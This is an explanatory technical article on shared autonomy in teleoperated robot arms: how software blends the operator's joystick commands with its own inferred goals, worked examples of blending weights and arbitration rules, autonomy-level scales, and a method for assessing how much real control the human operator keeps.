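# Shared autonomy and the human operator's authority over teleoperated robots

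## Teleoperation, shared autonomy and operator authority

Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance. Engineers first built teleoperated arms to handle radioactive material, and people now use such robots to disarm explosives, operate on patients and work in places too dangerous or too far away to enter. In many of these robots, software now estimates what the operator is trying to do and alters or completes the commanded movement to suit. Engineers call this shared autonomy or shared control, and it leaves open which decisions the operator still makes.

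In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used a computer search to find a failure in which a robot arm stops at the wrong bottle. Two bottles stand on a table, one close behind the other, and the operator uses a joystick to steer the arm towards the farther one. The arm stops at the nearer bottle, although the operator keeps steering towards the other. The search program varied the positions of the bottles and the commands of a simulated user, and kept the runs in which the arm took longest to reach the right bottle. Fontaine and Nikolaidis then reproduced the failure on a real arm with a real joystick.

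The steering in this case was close to perfect, but the goal inference, the software's running estimate of what the operator wanted, was wrong. As the gripper came near the first bottle, the estimate shifted almost entirely to that bottle, and the software produced a motion towards it that cancelled the operator's gentle command. A real operator could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick to its limit and eventually reached the far bottle, but would have had to "fight" the robot, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis put it.

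### Four modes of control

In direct teleoperation, the operator commands every movement without help from software. Raymond Goertz's manipulators of the 1940s and 1950s are the clearest example. The handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) describes pairs of arms that Goertz joined by gears, linkages and cables. The arm on the radioactive side of a shielding wall copied the operator's hand movements, and the operator felt the forces on that arm.

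In supervisory control, at the opposite end of the range, the operator sets goals, watches the robot carry them out and intervenes when needed. NASA runs its Mars rovers this way because signals take minutes to arrive. The operator defines where a movement should end, and the rover uses its own sensors to get there.

Shared autonomy falls between these two. The operator's input and the software's commands together determine what the robot does, often at the same instant. Surgical researchers have proposed using it to operate on a beating heart. The software senses the heart's motion and adds it to the surgeon's commands, so the instruments move with the heart and the surgeon can work as if it were still.

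In traded control, the operator and the machine take turns. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) uses the term for a robot that takes over and carries out a whole sub-task by itself. The 2026 review *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, gives the example of "autocomplete" systems, in which the software follows the start of the operator's movement and takes over once its confidence that it can finish the job is high enough.

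Real robots mix these modes and may switch between several during a single task. One proposed terminology reserves "shared control" for systems in which a person adjusts the level of autonomy and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust it automatically, but Hagenow and colleagues found so much overlap in practice that they treat the two terms as synonyms. A manufacturer's label is therefore poor evidence of what the operator controls.

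### Where the terms came from

The earliest of these ideas, supervisory control, was proposed to deal with delay. By 1965, William Ferrell's experiments had shown that people operating a remote arm over a delayed link alternate between moving and waiting to see the result. Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan (1967) proposed that manipulators on the Moon and beyond have a computer at the remote site that could handle small matters by itself while people on Earth supervised it.

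Shared control appeared in the early 1970s, during work on an autonomous control subsystem at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to Hagenow and colleagues, these first systems observed the user's inputs, inferred the intended task and took control actions to match. Engineers at the time classed shared control and traded control as types of supervisory control.

"Shared autonomy" entered robotics nearly twenty years later with ROTEX, a German robot arm that flew on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1993. Operators on the ground saw the result of a command six to seven seconds after sending it, which ruled out feeding forces back to their hands. They worked with a simulation that showed the predicted result immediately, while the arm made fine corrections using its own sensors.

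The inference that failed with the two bottles is an old idea, but software can now guess at a wider range of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose a list of goals, such as "open the oven" or "clean the plate", from a description of the scene, and replaces the list as the scene changes.

### Why designers add autonomy

A robot arm that can place its gripper at any point and any angle needs commands in six dimensions, but a joystick commonly has only two. In the experiment in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), people using a two-axis joystick had to press buttons to switch between five control modes, each covering part of the arm's motion.

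In a later chapter on research needs for space teleoperation, Sheridan observed that operators very easily lose track of the remote arm's position, orientation and speed. Video makes this worse because it gives no peripheral vision and little sense of depth. Delay adds to the difficulty, but Sheridan noted that even on a fast link, a distant operator may react too slowly to prevent a collision or a dropped object.

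Fatigue is another reason to give operators assistance. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, call steering a robot through every motion "slow and tiresome". In their experiment, eight students guided a robot's arm by moving their own bodies. On hard tasks, when the software was aiming at the right object, all eight preferred the stronger of two levels of assistance. The 12 participants in the study by Fu and colleagues did about as well, and about as fast, with direct teleoperation as with the new method, but with the new method they spent less of that time working the joystick, and 11 of them liked it best.

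People who control a robot arm through muscle signals or a brain interface usually cannot complete a task from their raw input alone, as Hagenow and colleagues point out. Taking the software away would leave them with fewer choices. Shared autonomy can thus enlarge an operator's authority as well as shrink it, and an assessment that assumed it only shrinks authority would get these cases wrong. However, a bad camera view and a slow link, which are good reasons to add software, also make it hard for the operator to see that the software has gone wrong.

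### The parts of operator authority

Operator authority is the operator's actual power over what the robot does. It has four parts: the operator can choose an action, has enough information and time to choose, can change or stop the action in time, and makes a choice that the outcome depends on. Any one of these can be missing when the other three are present.

An operator's ability to choose a goal depends on which goals the software can recognise. The software usually infers the goal from a list of candidates, and an operator whose goal is missing from the list may get help towards something else. Designers can guard against this by having the software withdraw its assistance when the operator's input points away from the motion for every goal on the list, as Fu and colleagues did.

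To know enough to choose, an operator must know, among other things, what the software is about to do. Dragan and Srinivasa told participants to reach for the farther of two objects and, in some trials, had the software aim at the nearer one. Participants commented afterwards that they could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was right. Operators can have the same difficulty when the software guesses correctly. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an arm moving towards a packet of tissues when a cup lies in the same direction. The user cannot tell which one the software has picked, and so does not know whether to keep steering or let go.

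In the experiment reported in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), the software's inferred goal matched the user's real goal more of the time when the interface gave feedback about the inferred goal. The inference software was identical in all the feedback conditions, so the gain must have come from people steering differently once they could see how the software had interpreted their input. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) reports that assistance without such communication did not notably reduce disagreement between human and robot, and in one scenario left more disagreement than no assistance at all.

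Whether an operator can stop or change a robot's action in time depends partly on how strongly the software influences the motion and partly on how long the operator has to respond. Fu and colleagues limited the software's share of the motion command to a tenth, and applied it only when the software's confidence in a goal passed 80 per cent, so that a user could always override it. They also left the opening and closing of the gripper entirely to the user. This second choice may matter more, because a user can steer against a drifting arm for several seconds and lose only time, whereas a gripper that closes on a thin glass may break it before the user can react.

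The operator's choice can stop affecting the outcome while their hand is still on the joystick. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) simulated an arm moving toward a goal that was not on the software's list, and tested a rule that gives the software more control as its best guess becomes more probable. Because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one, a goal that fits the operator's movements badly can still get nearly all the probability if the others fit slightly worse. This happened within a short stretch of the movement, and the operator's share of control fell to zero.

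Eleven people then used the simulated arm under a milder rule, which gave the software more control as the arm got closer to the guessed goal. It still pulled them towards a goal they did not want. Zurek and colleagues noted anecdotally that it kept users from pouring at all in a pouring task. The rule still scored best for efficiency of motion on that task, because the software smoothed out the users' uneven commands while moving the arm towards the wrong goal. That score alone would therefore be a misleading basis for choosing a system. The researchers' own method measures how well the best guess explains the operator's input in absolute terms, and hands control back when the fit is poor. Users made smaller errors with it than with the milder rule on tasks that were not on the software's list, and it did no worse when their goal was listed.

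An operator can have authority in this sense over some of a robot's decisions but not others. The team that directs a Mars rover chooses where it goes, but cannot stop a wheel the moment it starts to slip.

A person's presence at the controls therefore establishes little about who decides what the robot does. The handbook chapter by Niemeyer and colleagues defines telerobotics as having the human user make "any high-level, planning, or cognitive decisions" while the robot carries them out mechanically. That definition fits Goertz's linked arms but not the two bottles, where the choice of object was the high-level decision and the software made it as long as the operator steered gently. Constant steering doesn't prove much either, because people also keep steering when the software has already identified their goal and would finish the task alone. The operator's own impression is better evidence,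 but still partial. On easy tasks, some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants preferred weaker assistance, even though it took slightly longer, because they felt more in control. But operators can feel in control without being able to change the result, so an assessor has to check directly whether they can.

### How thin the evidence is

Hagenow and colleagues searched three leading general robotics publications for papers from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned shared control or shared autonomy. They found 405 and kept 195 after screening. Of these, 41 had fewer than two participants, typically because the researchers ran no user study or demonstrated the system themselves. Studies with more than two participants had a median of 10 participants. Most experiments lasted less than an hour.

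The work also clusters in a few settings. Of the papers, 49 cover assistive robots, 46 general manipulation, 35 medical robots and three emergency response. The review leaves out specialist conferences, so it probably undercounts surgery in particular, and some of the small studies recruited experts such as surgeons. Even so, this literature contains almost nothing on how rescue workers fare with shared autonomy after six months on the job.

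The research is also limited by what it measures. The most common instrument in the 195 papers is a workload questionnaire, followed by measures such as tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. These show whether the operator and the software did the job together, but not whether the operator could have changed the outcome.

Small studies are still useful for some purposes, such as proving that a failure can happen. One clear case is enough for that, and the search that found the bottle failure needed no human participants. But a study of a dozen students at a table cannot measure how often the software guesses wrong in service, or how often a trained operator catches the mistake.

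### The order of the assessment

Because there is so little general evidence, a reader has to examine the particular robot, starting with the path from command to motion. Nobody can say what the operator decides without knowing the arbitration, the rule that combines or chooses between the operator's command and the software's. The reader can then list the consequential decisions, meaning choices that can cause serious harm or that nobody could undo before the operator had time to react. Some of these will be delegated decisions, which the software settles regardless of what the operator would have preferred.

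The next step is to check whether latency, the delay between acting and seeing the effect, leaves the operator time to make the decisions that supposedly remain with them, and whether a person watching this robot for hours would notice an error and correct it. The step after that is to measure how much the outcome varies with what the operator does. Testing, record-keeping and legal requirements come last, since they can only protect the operator's authority once someone has identified where it lies.

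## Tracing how the operator's command becomes the robot's motion

In a robot with shared autonomy, a command typically goes through six steps between the operator's hand and the motors. The software maps the operator's input onto the robot's body, infers a goal from the input, computes its own command for reaching that goal, combines the two commands, checks the result against safety limits, and passes it to the motors. The operator then sees the robot move and steers again. Designers sometimes merge steps or leave some out. At any step, the software can make a decision that the operator would otherwise have made.

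### From the joystick to an inferred goal

Neither a joystick nor a human arm moves the way a robot's arm does, so the system must first translate the operator's input into robot motion. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, call this translation retargeting. Designers usually fix the mapping in advance, though some let the operator shift it. For example, a surgeon using the da Vinci robot can press a clutch that pauses teleoperation while they return their hands to a comfortable position.

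Translating the operator's command into motion can take decisions away from the operator. Hagenow and colleagues describe software that learns from demonstrations how to turn a one- or two-axis input into the movement of a whole arm. Some versions change the mapping as the user's intent becomes clearer, so the same push on the joystick produces a different movement later in the task. The operator can reach only the movements that the learned mapping offers, even if the robot blends none of its own commands with the operator's and its maker could truthfully say that every movement follows the joystick.

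A common way to infer the goal is to keep a probability for each candidate and update it with Bayes' rule. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, did this at Amazon for an arm that picks items out of a tote. Their software starts with six objects, all equally probable. At each update it multiplies an object's probability by two numbers, one for how well the operator's steering fits that object and one for how well the operator's gaze fits it:

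b_new(g) ∝ P(steering | g) · P(gaze | g) · b_old(g)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g. The software ignores glances shorter than 100 milliseconds, and on average it reached 90 per cent confidence in one object after 2.6 seconds.

This calculation is open to the error that Zurek and colleagues identified, in which a poor candidate wins because the others are worse. Feedback can cause a second kind of error. Genua and colleagues describe the steering evidence in one place as the operator's directional input and in another as the motion of the robot's arm. The joystick signal comes from the operator alone, but the software partly controls the arm's motion. If the arm's motion is the evidence, a wrong guess that pulls the arm towards the wrong object would produce evidence that supports the guess.

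Simpler methods make cruder mistakes. In the 2012 experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, the software assumed the user wanted whichever object was nearest to the user's own arm, so a wrong guess lasted until the arm moved closer to the right object. A trained neural network can pick up subtler cues from gaze, movement or muscle signals, but Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues note in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) that such networks often lack transparency and struggle with goals outside their training data.

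Once it has a goal, the software computes its own command, such as the next step along the shortest path. This command may be unacceptable even if the goal is correct. For example, the software may plan to pass an obstacle on the left when the operator has a good reason to go right.

### The blending rule

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that several existing kinds of assistance fit a single scheme, which engineers usually write as a weighted sum:

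a = α·a_robot + (1 − α)·a_user

In this formula, a_user is the operator's command after mapping, a_robot is the software's command, and a is the command the robot executes. The blending weight α is the software's share. At α = 0 the operator has direct control, and at α = 1 the operator's command has no effect. Some researchers, including Zurek and colleagues, use α for the human's share instead, so readers need to check which convention a technical document uses.

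Suppose the operator pushes the joystick straight ahead, a command of (1, 0), while the software commands sideways motion, (0, 1), towards an object it has selected. With α = 0.8, the robot executes (0.2, 0.8), so it moves mostly sideways and goes forward at only a fifth of the speed the operator commanded. To cancel the sideways motion, the operator would need a sideways command y such that 0.8 + 0.2y = 0, or y = −4. If the joystick's range ends at −1, pushing it fully in the opposite direction still leaves the robot moving sideways at 0.6.

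To cancel a full software command, the operator needs a command of −α/(1 − α), which is −0.11 at α = 0.1, −1 at α = 0.5 and −9 at α = 0.9. If both commands are limited to a magnitude of 1 and α stays fixed above 0.5, the operator cannot cancel a full software command. At exactly 0.5, the operator can cancel it and stop the robot, but cannot reverse the motion.

An operator who resists the assistance can lose speed even when α is below 0.5. Some joysticks limit the total deflection, not each axis separately. At α = 0.4, an operator with such a joystick needs 0.67 of the full deflection to cancel the sideways drift, which leaves about 0.75 for going forward. The operator still decides the direction, but the robot moves forward at only about 0.45 of full speed.

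Designers commonly let α rise with the software's confidence in the inferred goal. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from their user study that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user. Their 2012 experiment measured confidence as c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance from the user's arm position to the guessed object and D is a constant. Confidence is zero at distance D or beyond and one at the object. A "timid" rule raised α with confidence up to a ceiling, so the user always kept some control. An "aggressive" rule took control from the user as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

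The eight users took 30.1 seconds longer on average when the software aimed at the wrong object than when it aimed at the right one. They also took 19.4 seconds longer with the aggressive rule than with the timid one, but that figure depends heavily on the experiment's design, which made the software wrong in half the trials. When the task was hard and the guess was right, every user was faster with the aggressive rule. A high α did the most harm when the guess was wrong, so an assessor cannot judge a value of α without knowing how often the goal inference fails.

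Distance is also a weak basis for confidence. Zurek and colleagues object that it ignores the history of the user's input. A weight that rises with proximity also peaks just before contact, when a mistake is most likely to break something. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes confidence estimates as noisy and easy to misread.

The shape of the curve that sets α also affects performance. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (2020) reports experiments in which a bell-shaped curve had a much higher success rate than the curve labelled "positive". It beat the "negative" curve by only 6 per cent on average, but people finished much faster with it. A robot can also have more than one α. Hagenow and colleagues describe a system with a different blending weight for each dimension of movement, so an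 operator might control the gripper's position almost fully and its angle hardly at all.

### Pushing back against the software

The example gives −4 because α stays fixed while the operator resists. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that lowers α. Their robot ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They left the model unchanged and mixed its output with gamepad commands in three ways.

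Under the takeover rule, α drops to 0 whenever the operator steers. Under equal blending it is 0.5. The third rule sets α by the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

α is 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0.002 when they are directly opposed. In the earlier example, where the commands are at right angles, the robot would execute (0.5, 0.5). If the operator also pushes slightly against the drift, with a sideways command of about −0.24, α falls to about 0.2 and the drift stops. α does not depend on how hard the operator pushes, so even a light push backwards takes control from the software, although the robot then moves only as fast as that push commands.

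Fourteen people tried all three rules in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm, which they watched through a webcam.

| Control | α while the operator steers | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | (no operator) | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Direct teleoperation | 0 | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 0.5 | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Angle-based blending | 0.002 to 0.998 | 75.0% | 67.2% |
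| Takeover | 0 | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, equal blending did no better than direct teleoperation. It also did not reduce workload, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to a task that required sustained motion directly against the model's commands. The formula predicts this, since two full and opposite commands add up to zero at α = 0.5.

The takeover results favour shared autonomy. On the real arm, success more than doubled under a rule that gives the operator complete control of the arm's movement whenever they steer, and people steered for only 44 per cent of the time. Part of the gain may come from the time limits, which were 30 seconds in simulation and 50 on the real arm. In a separate simulated test with expert users, tripling the time limit raised the share of subtasks completed by direct teleoperation from 47 to 87 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for angle-based blending.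 A man with quadriplegia who was already very experienced with robot arms finished faster with shared autonomy on the real arm and succeeded equally often, but he ranked direct teleoperation first.

The success rates don't measure what happens when the operator lets go of the controls. Under all three rules, α then returns to 1 and the model controls the robot alone. The gripper is handled separately: after the operator opens or closes it on the real arm, the model cannot change it for five seconds. If the operator picks up something fragile and pauses for longer than that, the model could open the gripper and drop it.

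In the opposite design, the robot moves only while the operator holds the joystick. In one experiment in *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model assisted only while the user was giving a command. With this design, the operator can stop the robot at any α by letting go, but can't redirect it if α is high. Being able to stop the robot may be enough wherever stopping is safe.

Some designs combine several signals to set the person's share of control. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), which describes a method for teaching robots through human corrections, this share grows when the person's movement diverges from the model's, when the model is uncertain and when the person's input is large. The software also smooths changes in the share so that the person can react to them, but this delays the full effect of a sudden correction in an emergency.

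### Methods without a simple blending weight

Hagenow and colleagues classed only 32 of their 195 papers as input blending, so an assessor will often meet something else.

Hindsight optimization, the method of Javdani and colleagues, chooses movements without first settling on a single goal. For each possible movement, the software estimates the cost that would remain for every candidate goal, such as the distance still to travel. It averages these costs according to the probability of each goal and picks the movement with the lowest average. If two cups stand side by side at the far end of a table, moving forward brings the robot closer to both, so the software can help before it knows which cup the operator wants. The name comes from a simplifying assumption that the true goal will become known after the next step. This keeps the computation manageable, but it also means the software never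 makes a movement just to find out what the operator wants. The operator's input matters mainly as evidence about the goal, so steering that does not shift the probabilities has little effect unless the designer adds a cost for departing from the operator's command.

Virtual fixtures are software walls that keep the tool out of a region and software guides that hold it to a path, as a ruler guides a pencil. The software enforces them by pushing back on the operator's hand through the controls or by overriding the input. One system in the review by Hagenow and colleagues guides the surgeon's needle during suturing. The operator controls the timing, the speed and every choice inside the permitted space, but whoever placed the fixture set the limits of that space in advance. An assessor can therefore inspect fixtures fairly easily by asking for a drawing of them. Fixtures fail when the drawing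 no longer matches the robot's surroundings, so some recent designs adjust a fixture when its guidance is wrong or let the user build one on the spot.

A safety filter intervenes less often. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* describes minimum-intervention control, in which the software checks whether the operator's command would lead to an unsafe state and replaces the command only if it would. In effect, α is 0 until the check fails and then jumps to 1. The operator keeps almost all control, but the definition of "unsafe" determines which commands are replaced. For example, a filter that keeps an arm clear of every surface also stops the operator from pushing a door open. The limit may also vary with the operator's attention, as in a collision-avoidance method mentioned by Hagenow and colleagues that allows closer passes when the operator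 is highly engaged.

Other designs divide the work by axis or function. For example, the operator might steer the arm while the software moves the camera. The operator then has full command of the arm, but the software determines what they see.

In traded control, the trigger for switching modes matters more than any weight. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the operator's estimated emotions as the trigger. The software analyses facial video, heart signals and arm movements, and adds the probabilities that the operator is tired, frustrated, stressed or sad. If the total stays above a threshold for one second, the software can begin an assisted movement with one of the robot's two arms. It then suspends the operator's commands to that arm until the movement ends, an error occurs or somebody stops it, even if the operator's mood improves sooner.

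In a study with 30 people, Liang and colleagues report up to 39.7 per cent more "productive" emotional states than with manual control, with similar task performance and a similar feeling of control. The operator can still issue a stop command and control the other arm. But a facial expression can start a movement they did not ask for, and they cannot steer the arm during that movement.

### Authority that follows uncertainty

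Genua and colleagues set the software's authority by how widely the probability is spread over the candidate goals. They measure this spread by entropy, H = −Σ b(g) log b(g), where b(g) is the probability of goal g, and divide it by its maximum so that H runs from 0, when one goal is certain, to 1, when all are equally likely. Using model predictive control, the software plans ten steps ahead and looks for a path that stays close to the operator's commanded position, with weight H, and close to the probable goals, with weight 1 − H. The path must also avoid obstacles and stay within speed limits.

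The mathematics leads back to the blending rule, though it looks very different. Because both penalties are squared distances with equal weights, the position with the lowest cost, without the safety limits, is a weighted average of the operator's commanded position and the average position of the goals, with α = 1 − H. If one of the six objects has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 2 per cent each, H is about 0.27 and α about 0.73.

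The formula can give the software most of the control when it has no basis for choosing between two objects. If two of the six objects have a probability of 50 per cent each and the other four have none, H is about 0.39 and α is still 0.61. The software's part of the command then draws the arm towards a point midway between the two objects.

In the test, 20 people picked items from the tote with this method and with two rival forms of predictive control. With this method they took 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with the rivals, and used at least 60 per cent less joystick input. The software's average share was 0.68, about three times the 0.23 of the faster rival, which had to be given the target in advance and helped only close to it. Yet people rated their control almost equally under these two methods, at 5.65 and 5.80 out of 7, and the difference was not statistically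 significant.

These results show a saving in effort. They show less about the operator's authority, because the study did not include direct teleoperation, gave participants the items in a fixed order, and never required them to change their minds while the arm was moving toward an object.

### Steering inside a learned policy

*SAPS* applies the operator's command after the model has computed a movement. Song and colleagues apply it while the model is still computing the movement. Their robot also uses π0.5, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements. At each step, the software nudges the sequence towards the joystick command.

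The method treats the command as an imprecise measurement of what the operator wants. The designer sets the imprecision as a variance, and a smaller variance gives the operator more authority. In the simplest case, the model's own proposals form a single bell curve, and the result is once more a weighted average:

α = σ²_user / (σ²_user + σ²_robot)

Here σ²_user is the variance the designer assigns to the operator's command, and σ²_robot is the variance of the model's proposals. If the model's variance is a quarter of the operator's, α is 0.8, as in the first example. The designer does not set σ²_robot. It depends on how widely the model's proposals vary at that moment, so the model gets more control when its proposals are more consistent, whether or not they are right.

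The designers' case against ordinary blending is strongest when the model proposes several distinct movements, as real models often do. Suppose the model could pass an obstacle on either side and chooses the left while the operator steers right. A weighted average of the two goes straight into the obstacle, a risk that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge for their own blending rules. Steering the model while it forms the movement favours the path on the right, which the operator asked for and the model can follow well. Song and colleagues compared the methods on one task, putting a grape in a drawer, and found that theirs was faster than direct control and produced shorter paths than either direct control or ordinary blending.

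In the main experiment, 17 novices rearranged objects on a table by voice and joystick. The robot made long movements by itself and asked for help just before grasping or releasing something, when its wrist camera showed an object close by and the model was about to move the gripper. The software then suspended the model's gripper command and left the grasp or release to the user, who could also step in at any other time by moving the joystick. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* the user always controls the gripper, but in this system handing the gripper to the user depends on a detector that was right for 81.2 per cent of test images.

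With this system people completed 91.3 per cent of the subtasks, compared with 96.3 per cent by joystick alone and 13.7 per cent when the model followed spoken instructions without a joystick. They took slightly longer than with the joystick alone (324.5 seconds against 305.9) but gave input for only 56.5 per cent of that time. They reported less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone, but trusted the system less. The assistance saved the most time for people who were slow with the joystick.

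Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the operator's correction resembles something the model might have done anyway. When it does not, the correction and the model may conflict. If the model has seriously misunderstood the instruction, local steering cannot reliably correct the error, so the operator has the least authority when the model is most wrong. Song and colleagues suggest that future versions detect such cases and fall back to pure teleoperation.

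### Whether learning hides the division of control

A learned model makes the reasons for the software's command harder to inspect, but the division of control can stay as easy to inspect as before. In *SAPS*, the two commands and α are separate numbers at every instant, so anyone can calculate how much each side contributed, even though nobody can say exactly why the model output a leftward command. The calculation would be the same with a completely different model.

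In *Assistron*, the operator's command and the model's tendencies merge inside the computation, so there is no separate α to inspect. The variance setting is known, but its effect changes with the scene. An assessor has to determine the division of control experimentally, by running the model on the same images with different operator commands and comparing the movements. Each run must also use the same random starting numbers, or chance differences will look like the operator's influence.

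Confidence is also harder to measure in these models. Hagenow and colleagues consider how to represent a generative model's uncertainty a key open challenge, which is a reason for caution about any robot that hands over control only when its model's uncertainty is high.

The obstacle example makes it plausible that steering from within follows the operator's intent better. But the direct evidence comes from a single task judged by time and path length, which don't measure whether people got the movement they wanted. For now, good documentation can explain much of how a command becomes motion in a robot that blends finished commands, but a robot that mixes them inside a model needs testing.

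### Documents and signals to request

The most useful number is the highest α the robot can reach while the operator steers against the software. If it is above 0.5 on any axis, the operator may be unable to cancel the software's motion on that axis. An assessor should also ask what α becomes when the operator lets go of the controls. The rest of the request can follow the command's path from the operator to the robot.

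| Step | Documents | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Input mapping | The mapping and any conditions that change it | Raw input; command after mapping |
| Goal inference | The list of goals, the evidence used and what happens when no goal fits | Probability of each goal over time |
| Software's command | Planner or model version; known failures | Command before arbitration |
| Arbitration | The formula, the meaning of α, its range on each axis, and any smoothing or switching triggers | α on each axis; changes of mode |
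| Safety filter | The limits, and who can change or override them | Each intervention and the command it replaced |
| Motors | Speed and force limits; stop behaviour | Command sent; measured motion |

With these signals, an assessor can pick moments when the operator and the software disagreed, apply the documented formula and compare the result with the command sent to the motors. If the two differ and the safety filter did not intervene, some undocumented step is changing the command, and the maker should explain it. For a robot that mixes commands inside a learned model, the assessor should ask for a copy of the model on which they can replay recorded input with the operator's command changed or removed.

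## Listing the consequential decisions and who makes them

The blending weight α describes how the operator and the software share control of a movement, but it can omit a decision entirely. For example, an arm might follow the joystick exactly until its fingers are around an object, then close them at a preset force. α is 0 for almost the whole task, but the operator can't control how hard the fingers squeeze, and so perhaps can't control whether the object breaks.

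To find these decisions, an assessor has to break the task into choices and record whether each is made by the operator, the software, or a designer who fixed the answer before operation began. It helps to write each choice as a question with at least two plausible answers. The step "grasp the vial", for example, involves several questions, including which vial to grasp, from which side and how hard.

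### Four functions within a decision

People and software can share even a single choice. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, provides a useful scheme for separating their parts in *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC/TR 60601-4-1, 2017), a technical report on devices with some autonomy. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) lists the scheme's four functions as generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option.

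Suppose a robot has to lift a pipe. Someone or something must work out the possible grips (generating), pick one (selecting), move the arm (executing) and watch whether the pipe slips (monitoring). If the software generates three grips and the operator selects one, the operator makes a real choice, but only among those three. If the operator does everything except the monitoring, the operator may not learn of a slip until the pipe has fallen.

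IEC wrote the document for manufacturers of medical equipment, and its worked examples include a leg exoskeleton and a defibrillator, but the functions apply just as well to a warehouse robot. The document is guidance only, and IEC states that it is not a basis for a test procedure, so no robot can "pass" it. It gives descriptive, binary and weighted methods of rating a device's degree of autonomy. Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, points out that the document gives no way to convert a rating from one method to another, so a buyer can compare two makers' ratings only if both used the same method.

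The IEC also recommends against describing a degree of autonomy as "automatic", and advises care with "autonomous", because people use that word for a high degree of autonomy without saying how high.

### What a level of automation leaves out

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out the best-known scale, which has ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person makes every decision and the computer at most carries it out. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or suggests an action. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person finds out afterwards.

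The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for operator authority, because an operator who does nothing prevents the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with four, one for each stage of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. A robot can then have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. For example, software might search a video feed for damaged valves with no human help, while the operator turns every valve by hand. The scales for the first two stages cover the camera and the display, which a scale about choosing and acting tends to overlook.

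A single level for a whole robot can hide a decision delegated to it, because the maker will tend to quote the level of the most visible choice. A robot that waits for approval before each grasp looks like level 5, but if it also sets its own grip force and never displays it, that decision is near the top of the scale. Giving each of the four stages its own level is better, but the choice of object and the choice of force would still share one level because both belong to the stage of selecting an action. It is safest to rate one decision at a time.

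People also apply the same autonomy level differently. Surgery has its own six-level scale. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts robotic bone milling at level 4 even though the surgeon validates the plan first, while *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* reserves level 4 for robots that select the plan themselves. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends that clinicians report four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI recommends, how far the work proceeds without input, and who sets goals, approves, overrides and is accountable for the result.

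Levels are also a weak guide to how well people will cope with the division of work they describe. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people run a simulated control task with different functions automated. People performed best when the computer carried out the chosen option, but they also found it harder to recover when that automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, conclude that models based on levels have been little use for predicting performance.

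### Three meanings of "autonomous"

A robot can decide a great deal even when its operator is busy the whole time. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that defined robot autonomy or implied a definition. Of these, 178 used the term to mean that the robot runs without a human operator. Kim and colleagues call this operator disinvolvement and distinguish it from how far the robot itself pursues a goal while running and how far its behaviour was left open before it started.

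Human and robot involvement can vary separately. The two shares need not add up to 100 per cent, although many models assume that 90 per cent human involvement leaves 10 per cent for the robot. For example, a drone swarm and its operator may both be very active. A robot that wanders at random has neither an operator nor a goal.

Operator involvement can hide who decides where a robot goes, as the arm in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) shows. Collier and colleagues rate the arm low on operator disinvolvement and high on the other two properties. It moved only while the participant used the joystick, which also set its speed. Its direction came from blending the participant's command with the software's, and in part of the study participants could use a dial to set α, the weight given to the software's command, anywhere from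 0 to 1. At 1, the joystick controlled only whether the arm moved and how fast, so pushing it away from the can on the table would still have moved the arm towards the can, and pushing harder would have moved it faster.

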